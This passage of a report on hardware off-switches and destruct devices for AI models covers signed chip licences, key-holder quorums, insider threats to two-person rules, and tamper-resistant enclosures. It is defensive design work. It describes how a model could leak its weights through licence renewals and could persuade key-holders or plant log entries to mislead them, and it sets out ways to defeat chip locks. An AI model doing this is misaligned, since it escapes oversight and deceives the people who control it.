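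The nonce prevents replay because an old licence is valid only for an old nonce. It also makes stockpiling harder, since nobody can sign a licence for a nonce that doesn't exist yet. A nonce has 128 bits, so repeats are extremely unlikely. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, using two licences per block per day for five years, would need about 3.65 trillion licences. (The paper gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The chance that a new nonce matches one of them is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>.

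Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control. He could try to make a block skip its check by disturbing its voltage or hitting it with a laser, but such attacks are unreliable, and he would have to succeed on thousands of circuits that make their checks at random times. He could also try to rewire the blocks with a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and depositing material on a chip. But the features on advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve, and the security circuits are right beside the ones he needs to keep working. The chip holds no secret he could steal, because a public key can check signatures but can't produce them.

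Thousands of identical blocks could still share one flaw, so Petrie proposes mixing several designs. Some would use a counter instead of random numbers. Others would use a secret key that the chip shares with the authoriser. A third kind would use no cryptography and would instead hold 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to include the 50 that the block requested. With monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know about half the bits after five years and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. At one attempt per second, that would take about a year for each block.

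Renewal leaves a data centre's air gap incomplete, because every chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces each time. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 gigabyte per renewal. A model that could replace the nonces with its own encrypted weights would need 2,000 renewals to send out 2 terabytes, or nearly three years at two renewals a day. It would also lose its permission to run, because the authoriser would be signing the wrong numbers. The leak would therefore be slow and easy to notice.

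### What engineers have built

Petrie reports neither a working security block nor a simulation of one. His size estimates are based on other engineers' published circuits for generating random numbers and checking signatures. Nobody has shown that thousands of blocks would fit into a commercial accelerator without slowing it down, or that a fault in one wouldn't lock out legitimate users.

Forzani's command switch is further along in development. He implemented it for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in register-transfer-level code, which describes a circuit in enough detail to simulate it. Tests confirmed that the switch accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones.

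The most complete hardware test used a smaller device, an FPGA, which is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate on the FPGA between a processor and an accelerator. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its full list of instructions along with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole job and marks the approval as used before passing on any instructions. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 genuine jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or resent. Each check added about ten microseconds, or about two milliseconds per pass of the test model, which takes 210 jobs.

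This is good evidence that a small circuit can enforce permission job by job. But the gate protects an embedded accelerator that is far less complex than a data-centre GPU, and El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks. The gate also depends on trusted control of its key, reset and configuration. A reset wipes its record of used approvals, so anyone who can reset the gate and load a new key can approve jobs themselves.

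An earlier demonstration restricted the model instead of the chip. CNAS reports that in November 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to prevent unauthorised use of an AI model.

### A quorum behind the licence

One person with the signing key could keep every chip running, or stop them all by refusing to sign. Requiring a quorum of signers prevents any one person from doing either. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that several regulators, or two-thirds of an approved group, should have to sign each licence.

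The voting rules work in reverse here because key-holders vote to keep the machines running. If renewal requires approval from five of seven key-holders, any three can stop the machines by withholding approval, which matches the numbers in Guillotine. If it requires four, a simple majority, stopping the machines takes four refusals. If it requires only three, stopping them takes five.

When the hardware stops unless its licence is renewed, a key-holder's absence counts as a refusal. Suppose, as before, that each key-holder has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable, and that they vote once a day on renewing the licence. The 5-of-7 rule would fail to renew it on 2.6 per cent of days, causing about nine unwanted stops a year. The 4-of-7 rule would cause about one a year, and the 3-of-7 rule about one every 16 years.

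The best remedy is to hold the vote well before the licence expires. If key-holders vote on Monday for a licence that expires on Friday, they have four days to find a missing colleague. But the chips could run for up to four days after a minority had refused to renew. A separate command to cut the power would stop them sooner, at least if the key-holders know where they are.

A hardware security module should enforce the quorum and guard a single signing key, because the embedded off-switch has its public keys built permanently into the chip. If each key-holder's public key were built in, replacing a key-holder who resigned would mean replacing the chips. With a module, the company only has to issue new tokens.

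### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, rejects all built-in kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argues that they create single points of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993, with a copy of each key held for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged users' confidence. Nvidia also notes that its GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous.

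The licensing proposals address several of these points. CNAS limits operating licences to chips in data centres, which would exempt a hospital scanner, and argues that the licences require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. In December 2024, CNAS cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a well-designed hardware control. It allows only legitimate system software to run on an iPhone, which deters theft and protects the owner's privacy. The embedded off-switch has no single point of failure on the chip, and because the chip needs permission to run, there is no "off" command for a hacker to send.

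The remaining weakness is the authoriser. An attacker who steals its private key can license any chip that trusts the matching public key, and one who destroys every copy of the key permanently disables those chips without physically damaging them. Petrie recommends quorums, hardware security modules, backups in different places and separate keys for different batches of chips. These measures reduce the danger, but one organisation could still stop a very large number of machines, and Nvidia is right to see that as a target. A national scheme covering a million chips would be a far more attractive target than a company's own device covering a single hall.

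Nvidia's other complaint is about control. It accepts remote wiping of smartphones because the feature is optional and the user controls it. By that standard, the complaint applies when a government or manufacturer holds the keys to someone else's machines, but not when a company installs a fail-safe in its own data centre and appoints its own key-holders.

Nvidia's own Sentry takes the same approach. It runs on separate BlueField processors, according to The Paypers' *Nvidia unveils two-layer AI agent safety tools*, so it puts no lock inside the GPU and doesn't disable the chip. A company vice president quoted in ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) says Sentry can quarantine a suspicious agent "in milliseconds".

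### Should silence ever destroy anything?

Guillotine, Control Room and the embedded off-switch all stop when expected signals don't arrive, and people can reverse the stop. A designer might want to go further and destroy the model if permission is absent for long enough, in case intruders have captured the key-holders or cut them off.

The difficulty is that ordinary faults cause silence too. Suppose the key-holders renew permission over one link that fails four times a year, for two hours on average. If the lengths of the failures follow the usual exponential pattern, the chance that one lasts longer than W hours is e<sup>−W/2</sup>. Suppose also that once in 50 years, a flood, a war or something similar cuts off the site for weeks. With a waiting period of W hours, the expected number of false firings per decade is:

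40 × e<sup>−W/2</sup> + 0.2

The last column below shows how many complete copies of the 2-terabyte model an intruder could take at 10 gigabits per second before the device fired.

| Waiting period | False firings per decade | Copies taken while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37 | 0.4 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 2 |
| 6 hours | 2.2 | 13 |
| 24 hours | 0.2 | 54 |
| 72 hours | 0.2 | 162 |

If the hardware waited only briefly enough to prevent theft, it would destroy the model several times a year. Waiting a day prevents almost all false firings from ordinary faults, but even waiting three days doesn't prevent those from rare, long faults. Even 0.2 false firings per decade is about 200 times the rate from mistaken votes under the 4-of-7 rule.

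Taking the machines offline after ten minutes of silence would be much safer. It would cause about four interruptions a year, and the model couldn't leave while the key-holders restored contact. A second link along a different route would cut ordinary interruptions to roughly one every 140 years, even with no waiting period, provided the two links failed independently.

A destructive timer also defeats the two-person rule, because one saboteur could cut the cable, prevent its repair, and let the device destroy the model without a single vote. The timer would also discourage key-holders from withholding permission, since a refusal might ruin the company instead of just pausing the work, so they would probably keep renewing a licence they had doubts about.

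Silence should therefore never destroy the only copy of anything, but it could reasonably erase a key that has a spare. Suppose the security module in the data hall erases its wrapping key after 24 hours of silence, while a second module in another city keeps a copy under the key-holders' quorum. After a false alarm, the key-holders vote to restore the key and lose perhaps a day's work. If thieves have taken the building, they have only encrypted disks, provided the power went off when the silence began and the module resisted tampering until its timer ran out. The key-holders can then vote to erase the spare too.

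## How can insiders misuse or defeat a two-person rule?

A two-person rule protects against a single corrupt or mistaken key-holder only if the second key-holder judges independently. A lock or security module can correctly register two approvals even when only one person is making the decision.

### Five ways two votes become one

The most obvious way is collusion. In 1998, Russia's security service said it had stopped a group of workers at a nuclear facility in the Chelyabinsk region from stealing 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material. Only two people need to conspire to fire a 2-of-3 device, and they may have worked the same shifts for years.

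The second way is coercion. In December 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland took relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the two men to help empty the vault in Belfast. The gang left with about £26.5 million. Dividing access between two employees didn't protect the bank, because the gang coerced both of them. It makes sense to keep the names of a destruct device's key-holders secret so that they are harder to target.

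A two-person rule can fail without criminal intent if one person defers to a senior colleague. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off run in fog without clearance. The flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and nobody pressed it. The two planes collided, killing 583 people. If one key-holder writes the other's performance reviews, the other may defer in the same way, leaving the decision largely to one person.

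Organisations sometimes give both keys to one person for convenience. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both its trading in Singapore and the office that checked and settled those trades. He hid his losses until they reached £827 million and the bank collapsed in 1995. A short-staffed data centre could likewise give one person both keys over a public holiday.

Finally, insiders can defeat a two-person rule by approving an action without checking it. In 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently, but he couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters (Carroll 2004, *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*). Each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

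A quorum offers much less protection when one key-holder copies another's decision. In the earlier example, two independent key-holders fire a 2-of-2 device wrongly 1 time in 10,000. If the second copies the first's decision half the time, the rate rises to about 1 in 200. Even if he copies it only one time in ten, the rate is about 1 in 900.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to the whole state. The agency's procedures let him send it without anyone else's approval.

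The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated. All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018) reproduces its first account of the sequence:

1. At 8:05 am, a night-shift supervisor started a drill by telephoning the day shift and pretending to be from the US military's Pacific Command. The recorded message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill."
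2. Other officers in the room understood that it was a drill. The officer at the alert terminal later said he had believed it was real.
3. At 8:07, he selected the template for a live alert. The software asked whether he was sure, and he clicked "yes".
4. At 8:12, the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones but didn't correct the message on phones that already had it.
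5. At 8:20, the agency announced on social media that the alert was false.
6. At 8:45, it sent a correction through the alert system itself, 38 minutes after the false warning.

The FCC's final report found that the main human error in Hawaii's false missile alert was a failure to hear or understand that the message was a test, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. It also describes a misunderstanding between the two shifts' supervisors. The state's investigation blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

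Afterwards, the agency told the FCC that two people would have to sign off on every test and live alert. A second person would probably have prevented this alert, since colleagues who heard the same recording had understood it correctly. The confirmation prompt was a much weaker safeguard because the person who had to answer it was already mistaken.

The correction took so long partly because the agency had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert. Once a destruct device has erased the only copy of a key, a mistake can't be corrected, so the second judgement has to come before the device fires.

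### A kill switch nobody had approved

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for an Ohio-based company for nearly twelve years. Fox News reports that a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to its systems. By August 2019, he had planted code that crashed servers and prevented colleagues from logging in.

He had also written a program called "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage employees' accounts. If the company disabled Lu's account, the program would lock out everyone else. The company disabled it in September 2019, and thousands of users around the world lost access.

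A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Lu's program was a dead-man design like those in the previous section, except that the permission it depended on was his own continued employment. The company triggered it by taking a normal precaution against a departing employee.

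The most direct way to stop him would have been to require a second person to approve every program before it ran on the company's servers. A reviewer would surely have asked why his program checked whether one particular employee still had an account. Thiergart and colleagues want a strict version of this rule for the machines that hold an AI model's weights. Those machines would run only code that had completed testing and been cryptographically signed.

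Other controls would have helped too. The company could have removed Lu's ability to run new code on its servers when it reduced his role, and searched for programs that depended on his account before disabling it. The draft SL5 standard calls for an insider-threat team that includes human resources, legal and security staff, because insider crimes often follow disputes at work. Such a team might have linked the demotion of a resentful developer to the repeated server crashes.

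A technician could similarly add a small timer to a destruct device's key-erasing circuit. The timer would trigger the erasure without a vote unless he reset it each month. Requiring a quorum for the official trigger doesn't protect against a hidden second trigger, so the two-person rule has to cover access to the cabinet too.

### When another guard makes things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. He gave three reasons. Guards may pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to catch what they miss, which he called social shirking. Managers may feel safer and take bigger risks. And any new guard might be an insider who helps attackers.

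Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how much the first reason depends on its assumptions. Sagan's example starts with a single guard who is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard independently stops an attack with probability p, n guards stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The table applies this formula to Sagan's assumption and to two of Bunn's alternatives, in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

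| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slightly more harm than good, and six guards are useless. Extra guards keep helping under Bunn's milder, multiplicative assumption. Bunn finds his version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces and presumably don't believe that a handful of guards reduces everyone's effectiveness to zero. But he concedes that nobody has published data showing which assumption is right.

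He adds some problems that Sagan didn't mention. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants had responded to the September 2001 attacks by giving existing staff longer hours, hiring people after weaker background checks, and holding down pay. An AI company that suddenly needed seven key-holders might do the same.

Later theoretical work supports parts of Sagan's argument. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing security force and found that adding insiders could make the system less secure overall. Shirking made this worse, but overconfidence alone did not have this effect. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a mathematical paper, shows that free-riding can make a larger team less reliable, unless members can shed much of their burden by reducing their effort only slightly. Both results come from models, so they show that these failures are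 possible but not how common they are.

### Why key-holders differ from guards

Sagan's point about additional insiders is much weaker for key-holders if firing the device and blocking it each take at least two people. A corrupt guard might open a gate alone, but a corrupt key-holder would need an accomplice to fire the device or block it. Bunn similarly notes that a larger force may have enough people for a two-person rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

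The protection from having more key-holders disappears if they can do more than vote. If each one also has a badge for the actuator room and knows how the wiring works, appointing seven instead of three adds four potential saboteurs. The company should therefore choose key-holders who don't maintain the equipment wherever it can.

Shirking has to be quite severe before it outweighs the benefit of a second vote. Suppose a sole key-holder turns his key wrongly 1 time in 100. Two people who must both agree do worse only if sharing the responsibility makes each of them wrong more than 1 time in 10. For a 2-of-3 group, the limit is about 1 time in 17. These limits assume that people make mistakes independently. If they copy one another, extra votes help much less.

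No voting rule can prevent overconfidence in the destruct device. A company that has one might run a more dangerous model than it otherwise would, or spend less on monitoring. One solution is for the company to ignore the device when deciding which models are safe enough to run.

In *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a panel at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Sagan recalls that his disagreement with Bunn made them realise how little good empirical work there was on the subject. This led them to edit a book of case studies together, which ends with a chapter called "A Worst Practice Guide to Insider Threats".

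The chapter lists several mistakes, including assuming that background checks solve the problem, that insiders never conspire, that colleagues will recognise warning signs, and that staff follow the security rules. Sagan firmly rejects the first assumption in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*. The last is especially relevant to a destruct device, because years may pass without an emergency and breaking a rule has no obvious effect.

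These lessons mostly come from places with much stricter vetting than any AI company. Even so, CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* reports that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

### Talking a key-holder round

An AI system might talk key-holders out of firing by explaining away an alarm, or into firing by describing an emergency that doesn't exist.

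The best evidence on how persuasive current AI systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

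The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
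|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

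Most of AI's advantage appears to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters vanished. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

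That is worrying for a key-holder who has to assess an alarm by reading a long technical explanation. The conversations took a median of 14 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, just over half of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples could leave the building in that time, so a model that could prolong the argument wouldn't have to win it. AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but the persuasion only needs to last the few minutes a key-holder takes to decide.

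However, conditions in the experiments were very different from those in a control room. The participants were online volunteers discussing policies with strangers, and they had little to lose by changing their minds. Key-holders would have training, written procedures and colleagues they know. They would also know that the system might be trying to deceive them, which the participants had no particular reason to suspect. AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. The experiments also measured changes in opinion, so a 14-point shift can't be read as a 14 per cent chance that a key-holder would turn a key.

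Hackenburg and colleagues found that hours of coaching barely helped skilled debaters compete with AI, which is a reason not to rely on training alone. They didn't study whether people can resist an AI system under suspicion, which is a different task, so their figures are not a basis for estimating how often key-holders would give in.

A better protection is for the key-holders to exchange no messages with the suspect model, another copy of it, or any assistant that reads its output once an alarm sounds. They should rely instead on a short, fixed set of readings, including those from the hard-wired meters described earlier. Slowing the model to human speed would only partly solve the problem, because the slowed version was still as persuasive as a champion debater.

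The model could also influence the key-holders indirectly. If another AI system summarises the logs, the suspect model may be able to write entries that mislead that system, and every key-holder would then receive the same false summary. One key-holder should therefore look at the raw readings before seeing anyone's interpretation.

### Choosing the key-holders

If all three key-holders of a 2-of-3 device report to the same director, he may be able to trigger or block it by calling two of them. The company should choose key-holders from different reporting lines, such as security, operations and research, and make it a disciplinary offence for a manager to pressure any of them.

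Better still, one or two could work for another organisation, such as the data centre's landlord or an independent safety body. They would have less to lose by defying the company's management. But an outsider may understand the system less well and depend on the company's staff for information, so he needs his own display of the hard-wired readings and enough training to interpret them.

Each key-holder should also write down a decision before hearing anyone else's, with a reason that refers to at least one reading. This takes perhaps a minute and makes copying harder. If they then talk by telephone, the most junior should speak first.

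Duress codes can help prevent a forced firing. A key-holder under threat enters a different passcode, which appears to work but doesn't count as a vote and silently alerts the others. The code doesn't help if his captors only want to keep him away, but the other two key-holders can still fire a 2-of-3 device without him.

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) has the most detailed personnel rules for AI companies. It divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, with the custodians of model weights at the top. All employees must fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and candidates for the top two levels must also be interviewed, as must their references. The standard requires companies to rescreen custodians every 13 months and employees at the lowest level every 18 months.

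The obligations increase with the level. Employees at level 3 report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at level 4 also give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can. They leave open whether companies will need the government's help, and whether laws in states such as California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they want.

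One of their rules requires at least one custodian to take part in any dual authorisation that involves the weights, which presumably includes erasing them. If a 2-of-3 group had only one custodian, that person alone could block a self-destruct. So at least two of the three must be custodians, and it is simpler if all three are.

In addition to two-person integrity, the draft requires a custodian to escort anyone else who enters the most protected areas for maintenance, including equipment suppliers. The company logs what these visitors do. Pairs of interlocking doors stop anyone from entering behind a colleague or on a borrowed badge. These rules would have made it difficult to add the hidden timer described earlier, provided the second person watched and understood the work.

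Rotation makes collusion harder to plan, which is why the NIST guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties. Suppose a company has nine key-holders, draws three at random for each shift, and activates only those three tokens. Two particular conspirators would then be on duty together for one shift in twelve, on average. Rotation works only if the company keeps the roster secret until the shift starts and forbids swaps.

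### Surprise drills

The company can't know whether its key-holders check alarms properly unless it tests them. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn recommends using these to measure how a guard force's size affects its performance. He wants independent teams to design the tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the possibility that they shirk. He also warns that guards who know about a test in advance may shirk less than usual.

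Useful drills often test whether key-holders will refuse an unjustified request. Testers might send an alarm that one of the hard-wired meters contradicts, or have a senior manager demand that key-holders trigger the self-destruct without evidence. Anyone who approves has either failed to check or deferred to the manager. Other drills should present a convincing emergency, so that key-holders don't learn to refuse every request.

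A group that passes 20 drills in a row could plausibly still have a true error rate as high as 14 per cent. It takes about 300 passes without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. If the company tested each of seven key-holders once a week, 300 drills would take about ten months, and the result would cover only the group's average error rate.

A drill could cause a real firing, much as Hawaii's drill caused a real alert. Disarming the device first would prevent this, but under a 2-of-3 rule that takes two key-holders, who would then know about the drill, so only the third could be surprised. A better arrangement is to put a referee in each key room, perhaps the colleague who already watches the key switch. The referee lets the key-holder decide and pick up the key, then stops him before he puts it in the lock. At least two referees would have to fail before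 a drill could destroy anything.

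## How can the device resist tampering and still be reached in an emergency?

Someone who can't win enough votes can attack the equipment instead, by cutting a cable, draining a battery or connecting their own wire to the relay. Strong locks and enclosures make that harder, but they can also slow key-holders trying to reach their switches in an emergency.

### Seals, strong boxes and meshes

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but doesn't prevent it. One example is a numbered seal on a cabinet door, which an intruder can easily break but can't easily replace with another bearing the same number. A tamper-resistant measure, such as a hardened steel enclosure, makes an attack too expensive for only some attackers. A tamper-respondent measure acts when it detects interference, for example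 by erasing keys when a sensing mesh breaks.

Seals only deter people who care about getting caught. A technician who wants to keep his job will probably leave a seal alone if a colleague checks it every morning, but a thief who plans to leave the country that afternoon won't. Tampering can also go unnoticed until the next inspection, so if someone disables the relay an hour after a daily check, the device could be useless for 23 hours.

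The four levels of FIPS 140-3, the US cryptographic standard, combine these measures. AMD's guide to the standard, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), describes the physical requirements.

| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure with numbered seals, which erases unprotected keys if someone tampers with a removable cover or door |
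| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, with protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults |

An attacker might get into a level 3 module by drilling through a side wall to avoid the door sensors. A level 4 module blocks this attack, so it is the better choice for protecting the wrapping key.

But NIST warns that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a module is secure. Its stated aim for protection is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That is hard for a leading AI model, since the draft SL5 standard assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. An enclosure mainly delays such attackers until guards arrive.

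Tamper protection for the accelerators is much less mature. Thiergart and colleagues want it around the computing cores and memory, but note that manufacturers' security designs do not currently cover physical attacks. Much of the research on protecting chips concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to let heat out without leaving a gap for a probe.

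### How a mesh works

A sensing mesh is a sheet of fine conducting tracks wrapped around the electronics, spaced closely enough that a drill is very likely to break one. A circuit inside continuously measures the tracks. If one breaks, the circuit cuts power to the memory holding the keys, erasing them almost immediately. CCC's *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), a talk at a hacker camp, also covers light detectors and temperature sensors in commercial security modules.

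The circuit has to keep working while the module is unplugged, so it needs a battery. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) describes decades of enclosures that relied on batteries. *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), a slide presentation by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the batteries as heavy, prone to running flat and limited to temperatures between 10 and 35 °C.

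When the battery goes flat in a module that protects a bank's keys from thieves, losing the keys is inconvenient but safe. On a destruct device, a flat battery erases the model if no spare key exists. O'Gara and colleagues suggest capacitors that could trigger the tamper response when a battery is almost empty. An AI company should instead have a low-battery alarm that goes off weeks earlier, and a second battery that staff can replace separately.

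### A cover that generates its own key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) gets a secret from small manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a cover of this kind that needs no battery. The general method has five steps:

1. The cover contains crossing tracks that act as many tiny capacitors. Their values vary slightly because no manufacturing process is perfect.
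2. When the module powers on, a circuit inside measures the pattern and converts it into a key. The module keeps no permanent copy of this key.
3. The key decrypts the module's other keys, which the module stores in encrypted form.
4. While the module is running, the circuit keeps measuring the cover and erases the decrypted keys if the pattern changes.
5. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the pattern changes. The next start produces the wrong key, so the stored keys remain unreadable.

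The module doesn't need a battery because it has no readable secret to erase when it is off.

Noise and temperature slightly change the measurements from one start to the next, so the circuit has to correct errors to get the same key each time. This correction can also hide an attack. Suppose the cover gives 200 readings. Ordinary noise changes up to six of them, and drilling a very fine hole changes four. If the circuit corrects six errors, it will miss the hole. If it corrects only three, it will detect the hole but may lock out the owner on a hot day.

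An earlier design erased the wrapping key by disconnecting both power supplies from the memory that held it. With a PUF, that would not be enough, because the module would recreate the cover's key when the power returned and use it to decrypt the wrapping key again. The trigger would have to erase the encrypted copy of the wrapping key as well, or permanently damage the cover, for example by burning through some of its tracks.

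### More than the chips

Each part of the device needs protection both from someone who wants to prevent a firing and from someone who wants to cause one. Even an excellent enclosure around the security module doesn't protect an exposed cable leading to it.

| Part | How to prevent a firing | How to cause one | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key switches | Put glue in the locks | Connect the wires behind a switch | Seals, and a second person in each room |
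| Wiring | Cut it | Feed in current from a battery | Steel pipes, separate routes and fault monitoring |
| Relay and breakers | Disconnect a coil | Close the relay by hand | A locked cabinet with a door alarm |
| Key module | Copy the key beforehand | Drill into the case | A mesh or PUF cover, and a controlled spare key |
| Power supply | Drain the battery | Disconnect the memory's supplies | A locked enclosure and voltage alarms |
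| Test records | Forge a successful test | Hide a fault that could cause a firing | Signed copies held by different departments |
| Accelerators | Bypass the destruct circuit | Set off a tamper sensor | Restricted access and tamper detection |

The test records matter because a saboteur needs the actuator to stay disabled, and if he can forge the next few test results, an ordinary monthly check won't expose him.

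The 2-of-3 trigger described earlier needs a wiring change. In that design, the voting happens at the switches, and a single cable carries the result to the relay in the data hall. Anyone who opened the steel pipe around that cable could connect a battery to it and fire the device without turning a key.

Counting the votes inside the actuator's cabinet is safer. Each key switch has its own cable to its own relay there, and the contacts of the three relays are wired so that any two can complete the firing circuit. The ten-second timer goes in the cabinet too. Someone who tampers with one cable can then cast or block only one vote. The cables should follow separate routes, because one hole in a shared pipe would give an intruder access to all three. Thiergart and colleagues also call for physically protected cabling between nearby secure areas.

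### Vibration, heat and repairs

O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts from tamper-responsive enclosures could interfere with training, even if such alerts are rare for any one chip. Neither they nor AMD's guide gives a false-trigger rate.

A simple model shows why the number of enclosures matters. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and its random noise follows a normal distribution. The table shows how often noise alone would exceed each alarm threshold, given in standard deviations from the usual reading.

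| Threshold | False alarms per year, one enclosure | False alarms per year, 100,000 enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 1.8 million |
| 6 | 0.06 | 6,200 |
| 7 | 0.00008 | 8 |

With a threshold of seven, noise would very rarely trigger one security module, but it would still cause eight false alarms a year across a large cluster. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let an attacker do more without being detected.

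Real disturbances are harder to deal with than random noise. A trolley that bumps a rack, or a failed cooling pump, could change the readings more than a careful attacker would, so no threshold would separate accidents from attacks. A cooling failure could also affect every enclosure in the hall at once, and if each responded by destroying its chip, one broken pump could do as much damage as a deliberate firing.

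O'Gara and colleagues list several ways a chip could destroy itself, including igniting a thin layer of reactive particles called nanothermite, releasing acid onto the silicon, and heating a material that expands and shatters the chip. They also suggest that different tamper sensors could check one another and set one another off. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents many false firings, but letting any sensor trigger all the others would spread one sensor's mistake.

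Repairs cause similar problems, because a technician can't replace a part inside a sealed enclosure without opening it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a large battery outside the protected area and a smaller one inside. Removing the large one would leave enough time for maintenance before the small one triggered a response, but an intruder would get the same delay. It is better to require the disarming quorum before anyone opens the enclosure, in addition to the usual rule against working alone. The company can also avoid many of these openings by enclosing only the key module and actuator cabinet instead of every accelerator.

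If drilling into the key module automatically erases the only wrapping key, one person with a drill can destroy the model without a vote. The module should therefore erase its key automatically only if the key-holders control a spare elsewhere. Tampering with the switches or wiring should sound an alarm and perhaps disconnect the network, but never destroy anything. Temperature alarms should shut the module down without erasing the key, because the model can influence the temperature.

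### The safe that would not open

A security measure can lock out the people it is supposed to serve. The root key ceremonies described earlier support DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures. The ceremony planned for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California, required equipment from a safe that wouldn't open.

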